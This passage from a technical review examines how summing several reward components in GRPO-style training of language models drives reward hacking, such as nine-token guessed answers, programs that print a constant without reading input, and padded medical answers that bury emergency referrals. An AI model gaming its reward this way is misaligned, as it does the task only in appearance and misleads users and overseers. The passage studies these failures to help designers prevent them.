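The averaged reward puts the easy action slightly ahead, although its true reward is less than a quarter of the other's. For any aggregation rule $f$ that treats the two components alike, the difference in expected reward is

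$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big)$$

which here is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.045$. All of it comes from the 9% of cases in which the wanted action fails and earns nothing. The easy action never fails, so it wins by being reliable.

The theorem covers every symmetric rule (one where swapping the components doesn't change the result) in which raising a component never lowers the result and earning one reward scores higher than earning none. Li and colleagues prove that if $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of the easy action to 1 from any starting policy.

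The proof compares the two actions using the same random draws. With probability $\eta$, both actions earn both rewards. Otherwise, the easy action earns exactly one reward, while the wanted action earns one with probability $\rho$ and none with probability $1-\rho$. The easy action's total reward is therefore never lower and sometimes higher. An output's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so the easy action always has the higher expected advantage.

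The wanted action may still become more likely at first, because the expected update to an action is its expected advantage multiplied by its current probability. Li and colleagues computed a case with groups of eight in which the policy starts by doing nothing useful 50% of the time, taking the wanted action 45% of the time and the easy one 5%. At first the wanted action becomes more likely, mostly by replacing doing nothing, and the true reward rises. Then the easy action becomes more likely, reaching 99% after about 10,000 updates, and the true reward falls towards 0.19. The true reward rises and falls much as Gao and colleagues measured for learned scorers, but here neither component contains an error.

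The easy action has the higher expected sum, so any method that maximises the sum should end up choosing it. The result also holds for ordinary policy-gradient training, so GRPO is not specifically at fault. Whether this is reward hacking depends on what the designers want. If they valued a short wrong answer as highly as a long correct one, they would have no reason to object. But suppose the true reward is $w_P$ times correctness plus $w_A$ times brevity, where $w_P$ is the larger. The outcome is then worse than the wanted action exactly when $\rho w_P > w_A$. The example meets this condition, since $\rho w_P$ is 0.81 and $w_A$ is 0.1.

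The theorem describes a much simpler process than real training. It assumes binary rewards, replaces each random update with its average, and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. It also covers only what happens eventually, which can take a long time. With $\eta = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.5$, one starting policy needed a million updates before the easy action reached 99%. Finally, the theorem assumes that $\eta$ is fixed, so the policy can never learn to write short, correct solutions more often. A real policy might learn to do so, and then the sum would reward it for both brevity and correctness.

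### Normalising each component first

Because components differ in scale and spread, a natural precaution is to standardise each one within the group before adding. MO-GRPO, one method of this kind, gives output $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_{ik} - \text{mean}_k}{\text{std}_k}$$

where $r_{ik}$ is its score on component $k$. Suppose that six answers in a group of eight are correct but long, one is short but wrong, and one is neither correct nor short.

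| Answer | Advantage under the plain sum | Correctness, standardised | Brevity, standardised | Advantage under MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long (six) | +0.38 | +0.58 | −0.38 | +0.20 |
| Wrong, short | +0.38 | −1.73 | +2.65 | +0.91 |
| Wrong, long | −2.65 | −1.73 | −0.38 | −2.11 |

The plain sum encourages the short wrong answer as much as each correct one. MO-GRPO encourages it more than four times as much, because short answers are rare in this group and standardising gives more weight to rare successes.

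The theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, so Li and colleagues computed its behaviour numerically. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, MO-GRPO ended at the easy action in fewer updates than the plain sum did. With $\eta = 0.2$ and the same start, it stayed with the wanted action, but it ended at the easy one when the start was less favourable to the wanted action.

### Tests on mathematics and programming

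Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models on two rewards, one for correctness and a second that was easier to earn. In mathematics, the second reward was for answers under 200 tokens in some runs and for a negative final answer in others. Rewarding negative answers imitates a flaw in a grader, and only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. In programming, the second reward was for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds or under 3 milliseconds, and no correct program ran in under 3. The table gives the share of held-out problems that a model solved in at least one of four attempts.

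| Extra reward | Model size | Untrained | Correctness alone | Equal-weight sum | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens | 1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.151 |
| Under 200 tokens | 4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.217 |
| Negative answer | 1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| Negative answer | 4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.021 |
| Under 60 ms | 1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.096 | 0.148 |
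| Under 60 ms | 4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.372 |
| Under 3 ms | 1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.000 | 0.016 |
| Under 3 ms | 4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 | 0.123 |

The brevity and 60-millisecond runs are more informative because a designer might sensibly choose those rewards and correct answers could earn them. Models trained for brevity cut their answers to about nine tokens, just a guess in the required template. Programs from the 60-millisecond runs became fast but wrong, and in published examples they print a constant without reading their input. The untrained models' mathematics scores are probably low because of a 512-token limit, which their answers nearly reached on average, so models trained on correctness alone are a fairer comparison.

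A small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$) did not prevent the collapse in mathematics, and with $\beta = 1$ the models hardly changed from their starting point. Using a larger model did not reliably prevent the collapse either. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on correctness plus negative answers kept pace with one trained on correctness alone for most of the run, then collapsed to an accuracy of 0.044, compared with 0.708 for the other model.

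There were exceptions. With the brevity reward, Llama-3.1-8B trained on the sum kept its accuracy at or above 0.55 by fitting its reasoning into the short limit, though training on correctness alone gave 0.766. Normalising each component did help Yuan and colleagues. With GDPO, which also standardises components separately, Qwen3-4B finished at an average accuracy of 52.5 instead of 37.5, still below the untrained model's 55.9.

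### Medical advice scored by checklist

A designer can plot each component separately when there are only two or three, but a rubric may have thirty. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied medical consultation, using Qwen3 models and a checklist for each question. The reward was the usual weighted sum of a judge's verdicts.

The study measured coverage and appropriateness after training. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which resemble the training checklists. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising physicians wrote and that training never used, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both. For the 4-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8-billion-parameter model's appropriateness also fell by more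 than half, from 62.5 to 29.5.

Answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer not bury the referral in text.

The criteria-based scoring method might itself have produced this result, so *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also used blind comparisons. Judges from two model families compared pairs of answers in both orders, without a rubric. Among the medical pairs with a consistent winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 94%. In science, the figures were 1% and 90%, apparently because DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the added length. Both judges usually preferred the trained model in general dialogue, and almost always in writing.

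### What the checklist rewarded

The incentive was visible before any training. The study edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward, in hundredths. Two other columns show how the same edits changed two grouped rewards. One groups the original items and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every item in it. The other is ProRubric, the study's remedy.

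| Edit | Weighted sum | Same items, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When item scores are added together, a policy could drop its most important advice, mention one more item and still score higher. ProRubric makes this harder by grouping the items. Before training, a language model sorts each checklist once into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause for something that voids the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives one yes-or-no verdict per group, and each group has the combined weight of its items.

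Suppose ten items of equal weight are split into groups of three, three and four, with the emergency referral in the group of four. One answer meets every item except the referral. Another meets every item in the group of four and in one group of three, but none in the remaining group. Adding the items gives the first answer 0.9 and the second 0.7. If only complete groups earn credit, the first gets 0.6 and the second still gets 0.7, so the answer with the referral scores higher.

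Grouping also changes which improvements are worth making. Suppose that the chances of meeting different items are independent, and let $p_j$ be the chance of meeting item $j$. Then the expected reward rises with $p_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{\text{weight of the group}}{\text{total weight}} \times \prod_{j \ne i} p_j$$

where the product runs over the other items in the group. In the group of four, if the policy meets each of the other three items half the time, the rate is $0.4 \times 0.125 = 0.05$, half what the sum would give. If it always meets the other three, the rate is 0.4.

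This may explain a weakness in the edit test. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the score only slightly, even under the grouped rewards, probably because the untrained answers seldom completed the group it belonged to and so had little credit to lose.

### How much of the damage comes from adding

Changing only how the items are combined recovered part of the loss. These are three-run averages for the 4-billion-parameter model.

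| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with critical items weighted more heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with a KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Sum, plus one item on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same items, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
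| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, plus one item on appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Shorter answers and different weights made almost no difference. The KL penalty preserved appropriateness mainly by preventing the model from learning. Grouping the original items without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. Having the judge read the whole checklist and give one overall score did slightly better, which is consistent with what Gunjal and colleagues found when they compared an overall score with the weighted sum.

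The row with one extra item complicates the study's conclusion that aggregation is the cause. The item asked whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. Adding it to the plain sum helped nearly as much as grouping did. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* leaves it out of ProRubric because it is close to what the physician criteria test. That is a fair reason when comparing methods, but it matters less to someone designing a reward. The study also cites Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who saw a similar reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* and blamed rubrics that leave important failures unspecified. Aggregation and incomplete rubrics probably both contribute, since the gains from grouping and from the extra item are largely additive.

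ProRubric's appropriateness is still 17 points below the untrained model's, and its answers average 9,800 characters, against 3,000 before training. It still adds group scores together, so extra material can earn credit. In blind medical comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric to the untrained model, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model. The benefit does not depend on strict all-or-nothing credit, because a version that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3. Merging everything into a single group reached 36.9, but about two thirds of the sampled groups of answers then had identical rewards, so GRPO could not learn from them.

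No physician graded these models' answers. On a separate set of medical answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another (agreement scores of 0.62 and 0.65). However, the measured loss of appropriateness depends on the judge, and was 8 points instead of 28 when Doubao-lite, a model related to the training judge, was the judge.

### When a sum is adequate

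In the two-component model, the easy action loses its lead when $\rho = 1$, because the wanted action then also earns a reward every time. A sum of equally hard components therefore favours neither action. Li and colleagues show that training then settles on whichever action was more probable at the start, which gives a true reward of either 0.91 or 0.19 when $\eta = 0.1$. Equal difficulty is enough only if the wanted action starts out more probable or the designers would accept either result.

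Adding rewards is safer when they are strongly correlated. At $\eta = 1$, any response that earns one reward earns the other, so the model can't gain one by giving up the other. Yuan and colleagues came close to this when they trained Qwen3-4B on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, all scored by one reward model. The plain sum raised all three scores, taking their average from 57.9 to 78.9. Adjusting the weights during training raised the average to only 79.5. However, the same reward model supplied the training reward and the final scores, so all three may have risen partly through a shared error.

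A sum also suits tasks in which more of one thing makes up for less of another. On ResearchQA, a test of scholarly answers where broad coverage is the aim, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 62.9 after training on the weighted sum and 61.1 with ProRubric. Writing also improved under the sum, gaining 16 points on a set of general criteria for appropriateness, while medicine lost 29, science 11 and dialogue 7. Naming an item without developing it brought almost no reward under the writing checklists, which may partly explain the gain. But it brought none in science either, and adding unrequested material raised the reward in all four fields, so the edit test would not have predicted that only writing would improve.

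## How component weights are set

Most of the sums that failed in the last section weighted every component equally. A component's influence on training can differ greatly from its assigned weight, so giving the important component a larger weight may not fix the problem.

### Nominal and effective weights

Suppose image A scores 6.5 for aesthetics, on a scale from 1 to 10, and 0.6 for spelling, on a scale from 0 to 1. Image B scores 5.5 and 1.0. With equal weights, the totals are 7.1 for A and 6.5 for B. Doubling the weight on spelling gives 7.7 and 7.5, so A still wins despite its worse spelling. B wins only if spelling has more than 2.5 times the weight of aesthetics.

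The same effect runs through GRPO. Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of component $k$ within a group, $z_{ik}$ the standardised score of output $i$ on that component, and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation of the weighted total. The advantage of output $i$ is then

$$A_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_R}\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k\,z_{ik}$$

The effective weight of a component is therefore $w_k\sigma_k$. A component with a weight of 1 and a spread of 0.5 counts for more than one with a weight of 3 and a spread of 0.1. The spread varies between prompts and during training. When all outputs in a group score the same on a component, its effective weight is zero.

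### Normalising each component separately

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, removes these differences in spread. Like MO-GRPO, it standardises each component within the group before adding. It multiplies each standardised score by the component's weight, adds the results, and then standardises the sums across the whole training batch, which contains groups for many prompts. This batch step keeps the updates from growing as a designer adds components, and without it some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge.

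They illustrate the difference with two outputs and two yes-or-no rewards. The table gives the advantages of the lower- and higher-scoring outputs. It uses the convention that divides by the group size minus one and omits the batch step.

| Rewards earned by the two outputs | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| None and one | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| None and both | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
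| One and both | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

When one of two outputs earns no reward, GRPO encourages the other equally strongly whether it earns one reward or both, while GDPO encourages it twice as strongly if it earns both.

Some differences between outputs still disappear under GDPO. In another example from Liu and colleagues, two outputs earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. All three totals are 1, so every GRPO advantage is zero. With equal weights, the GDPO advantages are also zero, although the paper says they would not be. The standardised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the second, so each output's scores sum to zero. Li and colleagues prove that this happens in any group where every output earns exactly one of two yes-or-no rewards. Unequal weights break the tie in favour of the heavier component, so the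 designer still has to decide which component matters more.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, extended the argument to continuous scores. They trained models to describe images, with separate rewards for correct statements, coverage of a reference caption and good prose. In an example with only two scores, two captions in a group of three score (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18). Whether the third scores (0.6, 0.6) or (0.3, 0.9), its total is 1.2 and GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.37. Normalising each score separately and adding the results gives 0.44 for the balanced caption and 0.27 for the lopsided one.

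Ye and colleagues' full method improved a 3-billion-parameter model on all three of their main benchmarks. An earlier method, CapRL, did better on the one that tests whether captions help to answer questions (82.6 against 75.0). But CapRL's captions were more than twice as long, and it lowered the model's score in comparisons of whole captions from −34.0 to −50.6, while Ye and colleagues' method raised it to −3.8. Ye and colleagues changed the rewards as well as the normalisation, so these figures don't isolate the effect of GDPO.

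Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO more directly by training three models on competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives percentages on AIME.

| Model | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Over limit, untrained | Over limit, GRPO | Over limit, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
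| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO and kept more answers within the limit, but no trained model was more accurate than its untrained version. The gaps between GDPO and GRPO were mostly smaller on the other four sets of problems, and GRPO did better in a few comparisons.

On programming tasks with three rewards, programs from the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's had fewer bugs. Liu and colleagues also trained models to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, GDPO raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 30.2% to 32.8% and its format compliance from 76.3% to 80.7%. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 1.7 points of accuracy. GDPO's advantage on this task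 is small enough to depend on the setup. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used the same two rewards and a newer version of the benchmark, and its 3-billion-parameter model scored 35.6% with GDPO and 36.3% with GRPO.

A simpler change is to keep the summed reward and drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation. An output that earns both rewards then gets twice the advantage of one that earns a single reward, as under GDPO. In the tool-calling runs, however, this version had 0% format compliance.

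### Why a small weight may not stay small

GRPO's division also affects what a small weight does. Suppose that two of eight outputs earn only an auxiliary reward, such as one for brevity, and six earn nothing. If the auxiliary reward has weight $w$, the mean is $0.25w$ and the standard deviation is $0.433w$. Each of the two outputs gets the advantage

$$\frac{w - 0.25w}{0.433w} = 1.73$$

If $K$ of $n$ outputs earn the reward, each of those $K$ outputs has an advantage of $\sqrt{(n-K)/K}$ for any weight above zero. The weight cancels, so a weight of 0.001 reinforces these outputs exactly as much as a weight of 1.

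The small weight on brevity makes a difference only when the group contains a correct answer. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and one of the six other outputs is correct but long. That output's advantage is +2.62, while the two brief, wrong outputs now get −0.13, so training no longer favors them. If outputs are independent, a policy that is right 5% of the time produces no correct answer in 66% of its groups of eight. At 20% accuracy, the figure falls to 17%.

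Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, using the flawed reward for negative answers as the auxiliary, with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but in every run nearly all answers became negative and accuracy fell to 0.02 or 0.03, compared with 0.31 for training on correctness alone.

They also tested the 0.9 and 0.1 weighting on two model sizes with both mathematics rewards. Accuracy is again the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

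| Auxiliary reward | Model size | Accuracy, correctness alone | Accuracy, 0.9 and 0.1 | Answers earning the auxiliary reward, 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens | 1.7B | 0.481 | 0.202 | 99.6% |
| Under 200 tokens | 4B | 0.634 | 0.213 | 100% |
| Negative answer | 1.7B | 0.481 | 0.040 | 99.9% |
| Negative answer | 4B | 0.634 | 0.616 | 4.1% |

In three settings, the weighting did little better than equal weights. In the fourth it worked, and the model gave negative answers about as often as one trained on correctness alone. The 4-billion-parameter model may have learned to answer correctly before it produced many negative answers, which initially made up only 0.5% of its output. Higher starting accuracy doesn't explain the result, because this model was the less accurate of the two before training. Randomly dropping the auxiliary reward from half the groups also worked in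 this setting and failed in the other three.

The three-action model from the last section shows how the safe weight depends on a prompt's difficulty. Suppose no output can earn both rewards, and let $\rho$ be the probability that the wanted action earns the correctness reward. The table gives the largest auxiliary weight, as a fraction of the weight on correctness, at which training still ends at the wanted action.

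| $\rho$ | No division by the standard deviation | GRPO, wanted action likelier at first | GRPO, easy action likelier at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A value of 1 means that any smaller auxiliary weight works, and 0 means that even a thousandth was too much. Without the division, training selects the action with the higher expected reward, so the limit is $\rho$. GRPO allows a larger auxiliary weight on easy prompts because the cancellation can also favour correctness. If seven outputs are correct and one earns only the auxiliary reward, that one gets an advantage of −2.65, however small the gap in reward. On hard prompts, the cancellation favours the auxiliary reward. A designer normally uses one set of weights for all prompts, so the hardest prompts determine which weights are safe.

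Under GDPO, a component with a small weight should have less influence. In the first example, correctness doesn't vary within the group and contributes nothing, while brevity contributes $0.1 \times 1.73 = 0.17$. The batch step then divides by the spread of advantages across all prompts, so brevity's contribution stays small if other groups contain both right and wrong answers. If correctness didn't vary within any group, the batch step would scale brevity's contribution back up to full strength.

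Liu and colleagues' experiment gives this limited support. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length for DeepSeek-R1-7B. At length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points under GDPO and 0.4 under GRPO. It clearly rose under both methods only at 0.25.

### Choosing weights by hand

Developers usually guess some weights, train, inspect the result and adjust. Yuan and colleagues gave accuracy twice the weight of format and length in their mathematics runs. Qwen3-4B finished with an accuracy of 45.9, which was higher than the 37.5 it reached with equal weights but still below the 55.9 it had before training. A larger ratio might have done better, but finding it would take more runs. Trying every combination of five values for each of three weights, with a fourth fixed, takes 125 runs.

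The result of such a search may also apply only to the model it was run on. Someone who tuned Li and colleagues' negative-answer setting on the 4-billion-parameter model could have settled on weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which failed completely on the smaller model. A low-compute search on a small model therefore gives little assurance that the weights will work on a large one, and vice versa.

Normalising the components and then weighting them equally avoids the search for weights, and Ban and colleagues do this in the image recipe described later. Equal weights are a reasonable default when a designer has no grounds for ranking the components, but designers usually do have grounds for ranking correctness and brevity.

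### Fitting weights to human choices

If people have compared pairs of outputs, a designer can estimate the weights from their choices. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only a small change. Let $d_k$ be the first output's score on component $k$ minus the second's. Then

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_k w_k d_k}}$$

and the fitted weights are those that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose the fit gives spelling a weight of 4 and aesthetics a weight of 1. An image that is 0.2 better on spelling and 0.5 worse on aesthetics has a weighted difference of $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$, which predicts that people choose it 57% of the time. Fitting also takes care of scale: if a designer multiplied every spelling score by ten, the fitted weight would shrink by the same factor.

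One set of weights may not suit every prompt. Spelling matters in an image of a shop sign, for instance, but not in one of a landscape. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) presents ArmoRM, a reward model for text that predicts separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. A small network, trained on human preferences, sets the weights based on the prompt.

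Fitted weights describe trade-offs among the outputs that people compared. If none of those images contained garbled lettering, the detector gave both images in every pair the same score, so $d_k$ was always zero and any weight on the detector would fit the data equally well. Garbled lettering may still become common later in training. The fit also assumes that an extra point of aesthetics is worth the same at every score level, but training may push aesthetics scores far beyond the range in the data. Collecting new comparisons during training would address both problems but would require more human work.

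### Changing the weights during training

Fixed weights do not adapt when a policy learns one component before another. In tool-calling runs by He and colleagues, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward stayed near zero for most of that time and rose later. Once a component has levelled off, the remaining differences in its score between outputs may be mostly noise.

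Normalising each component separately enlarges the noise in components that barely vary. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a nearly perfect component varies by only 0.05 across four outputs, while a second component separates one real success from three failures.

| Output | Nearly perfect component, standardised | Second component, standardised | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the real success) | −1.41 | +1.73 | +0.32 |
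| 2 | +1.41 | −0.58 | +0.84 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Training reinforces Output 2 the most because of a meaningless difference of 0.05. Summing the raw scores avoids this error here, but causes a similar one when the second component's real differences are tiny.

Their method, SAW, weights each component by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, as a share of the total:

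$$w_k = \frac{\sigma_k/\mu_k}{\sum_l \sigma_l/\mu_l}$$

SAW measures $\sigma_k$ and $\mu_k$ over the whole batch. With GDPO, it also multiplies the weights by the number of components, so that they average 1. If the four outputs form a batch and the nearly perfect component has a mean of 0.95, the coefficients of variation are 0.04 and 1.73, which give weights of about 0.04 and 1.96. Output 1 now gets +3.33 and output 2 gets −1.07.

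The measured gains were small. Adding SAW to GRPO raised overall tool-calling accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 36.27% to 36.35% for the larger one. Adding it to GDPO raised accuracy by 0.2 and 1.0 points.

SAW also needs scores with a meaningful zero, because shifting every score by a constant changes the coefficient of variation. Preference scores of 1 and 2 have a coefficient of variation of 0.33, while scores of 101 and 102, which predict the same human choices, have one of 0.005. He and colleagues subtract the lowest possible score from a component that can be negative, and suggest using the lowest score in the batch when a learned scorer has no known minimum. If the batch minimum is used, one unusually bad image can change the weight of the whole component. SAW is therefore easier to justify for programmatic checks than for the preference rewards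 common in image generation.

Yuan and colleagues' method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), uses three signals. All scores must lie on comparable scales, with higher values better. Every weight starts at 1. After each policy update, AMRP revises a running average $\mu_i$ of each component's score, along with its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in its average, $\Delta_i$. It then computes

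$$S_i = \text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big),\quad V_i = 1 + \lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i+\epsilon},\quad P_i = \text{softplus}(-k_p\Delta_i)$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the mean of the components' averages, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\text{softplus}(z) = \ln(1+e^z)$ is a smooth function that is always positive. $S_i$ is large for a component that lags behind the others, $V_i$ for one whose scores vary widely, and $P_i$ for one that has stalled or is getting worse. With $K$ components, the new weights are

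$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_iV_iP_i}{\sum_j S_jV_jP_j}$$

The defaults are $k_s = k_p = 5$ and $\lambda = 1$. If 20% of answers are correct, 80% meet the format requirement, 80% meet the length requirement, and these rates have not changed recently, then $P_i$ is the same for all three components and cancels.

| Component | Average score | $S_i$ | $V_i$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.2 | 2.13 | 3.0 | 2.61 |
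| Format | 0.8 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.19 |
| Length | 0.8 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.19 |

With equal weights, a short, well-formatted wrong answer received twice the reward of a correct answer that was neither short nor well formatted. With the current weights, the wrong answer receives 0.39 and the correct one receives 2.61.

On Qwen3-4B, AMRP reached an average accuracy of 60.7, against 37.5 for fixed equal weights and 55.9 before training. It scored lower than equal weights on format compliance (70.2 against 94.4) and length (69.3 against 94.2). Most of that loss came from harder problems, with format compliance at 93.2 on MATH but 42.7 on AIME. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to long solutions, which often reached the generation limit before the model had closed the required tags. Someone reading the solutions would probably still prefer AMRP's results, but a program that rejects badly formatted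 answers would reject far more of them.

Other models showed less of a conflict. DeepSeek-Math-7B gained 2.7 points of accuracy and lost only 0.6 points of format compliance. In the experiments on cited answers, AMRP raised correctness and citation quality for both models on both sets of questions. One of these gains looks anomalous. On ELI5, the correctness of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 14.8 with fixed weights to 65.3 with AMRP, while that of Qwen3-4B rose only from 18.0 to 23.5. An automatic evaluator produced these scores, so someone should check the Llama answers by hand before relying on the result.

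The form of the weighting rule affects accuracy. Yuan and colleagues also tested two simpler rules from *DRBO* (2025) on Qwen3-4B. Favouring the lowest-scoring component gave an accuracy of 43.5, and favouring the fastest-improving one gave 51.2. Removing any one of AMRP's three signals lowered accuracy by 3.6 to 4.5 points. However, the progress signal usually changes the weights very little. A component that gains 0.01 per step has a $P_i$ of 0.67 instead of 0.69, so some of the 3.6 points lost without this signal may be ordinary variation between runs.

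Part of the benefit also comes from the training algorithm. With PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict reward, fixed equal weights already gave an accuracy of 54.3, and AMRP raised it to 57.8. With GDPO, AMRP raised accuracy from 52.5 to 57.2, still less than it achieved with plain GRPO. Giving accuracy twice the prior weight of the other components did not help AMRP, which then reached 60.2.

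SAW and AMRP both give more weight to rare rewards, whether or not the extra weight is warranted. Before training, 6.8% of the answers from Li and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model were correct and 0.7% were negative. Under the formulas above, either method would initially give about three quarters of the total weight to negative answers. That share would fall as negative answers became common, but by then the policy would have learned to produce them. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AMRP does not check whether the rewards are valid.

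### Choosing the balance after training

*Rewarded Soups* (Ramé et al., 2023) postponed the choice. The method makes several copies of one starting model, trains each copy on a different reward, and then averages their parameters:

$$\theta = \lambda_1\theta_1 + \dots + \lambda_n\theta_n, \qquad \lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n = 1$$

With two rewards, a designer can train one model on each and compare eleven mixtures of the two models, from all of the first to all of the second in steps of a tenth. Training on eleven weighted sums of the rewards would take eleven runs. The designer can also look at the outputs before choosing a mixture, which is easier than predicting how a numerical weight will affect them.

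The averaged model isn't guaranteed to behave like one trained on the corresponding mixture of rewards. Each copy also trains on a single score, with no other component to limit how it exploits that score. If one copy learns to produce over-saturated images and another learns to produce distorted objects, their average may have some of both faults. Model averaging is still used, including in Ban and colleagues' recipe, but it doesn't prevent the copies from exploiting flaws in their rewards.

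### What no weighting can do

Some outputs cannot rank first under a weighted sum, whatever the weights. For example, three outputs might score (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45) on two components. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced output always gets 0.45, while at least one of the others gets 0.5 or more. Ranking the outputs by the lower of their two scores would put the balanced one first.

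A weighted sum also cannot guarantee that a gain on one component will never offset a loss on another. A loss of $\delta$ on one component lowers the total by $w_1\delta$, and a gain of $w_1\delta/w_2$ on another makes up for it. Raising $w_1$ increases the gain required but doesn't make the loss impossible to offset. In the example of garbled lettering that adds 1.5 to the preference score, a penalty of 3 would be enough. It would not be enough if the policy found an image whose lettering added 3.5, which is possible because preference scores have no upper limit.

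A very large penalty also causes problems. If a detector flags one image in a group of four and the penalty is 100, the flagged image gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get almost exactly +0.58 each. These advantages barely indicate which of the other three is best, and if the detector was wrong, GRPO trains the model strongly away from a good image.

When all components have upper limits, a large enough weight on correctness can guarantee that a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, as weights of 0.9 and 0.1 do. This weighting still failed in three of Li and colleagues' four settings because many groups contained no correct answer. Preventing that failure requires withholding the auxiliary reward from wrong answers. Liu and colleagues found that weights became more useful after this change. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, lowering its weight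 from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

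## Caps, thresholds and constrained optimisation

Preference scores have no upper limit, so a large enough gain can outweigh any fixed penalty. A designer can cap the score $r$ at a ceiling $c$ by training on $\min(r, c)$, but then all outputs above the ceiling get the same score. A saturating transform levels off gradually, so their scores still differ slightly.

### A sum that acts as a soft "and"

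Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived such a transform from the Bradley–Terry formula. They compare each output with a reference output for the same prompt and count it as good if people would prefer it to the reference. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the probability of being good is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, and the new reward is its logarithm:

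$$u = \ln \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

| Score minus reference score | Probability of being good | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | −4.02 |
| −2 | 0.119 | −2.13 |
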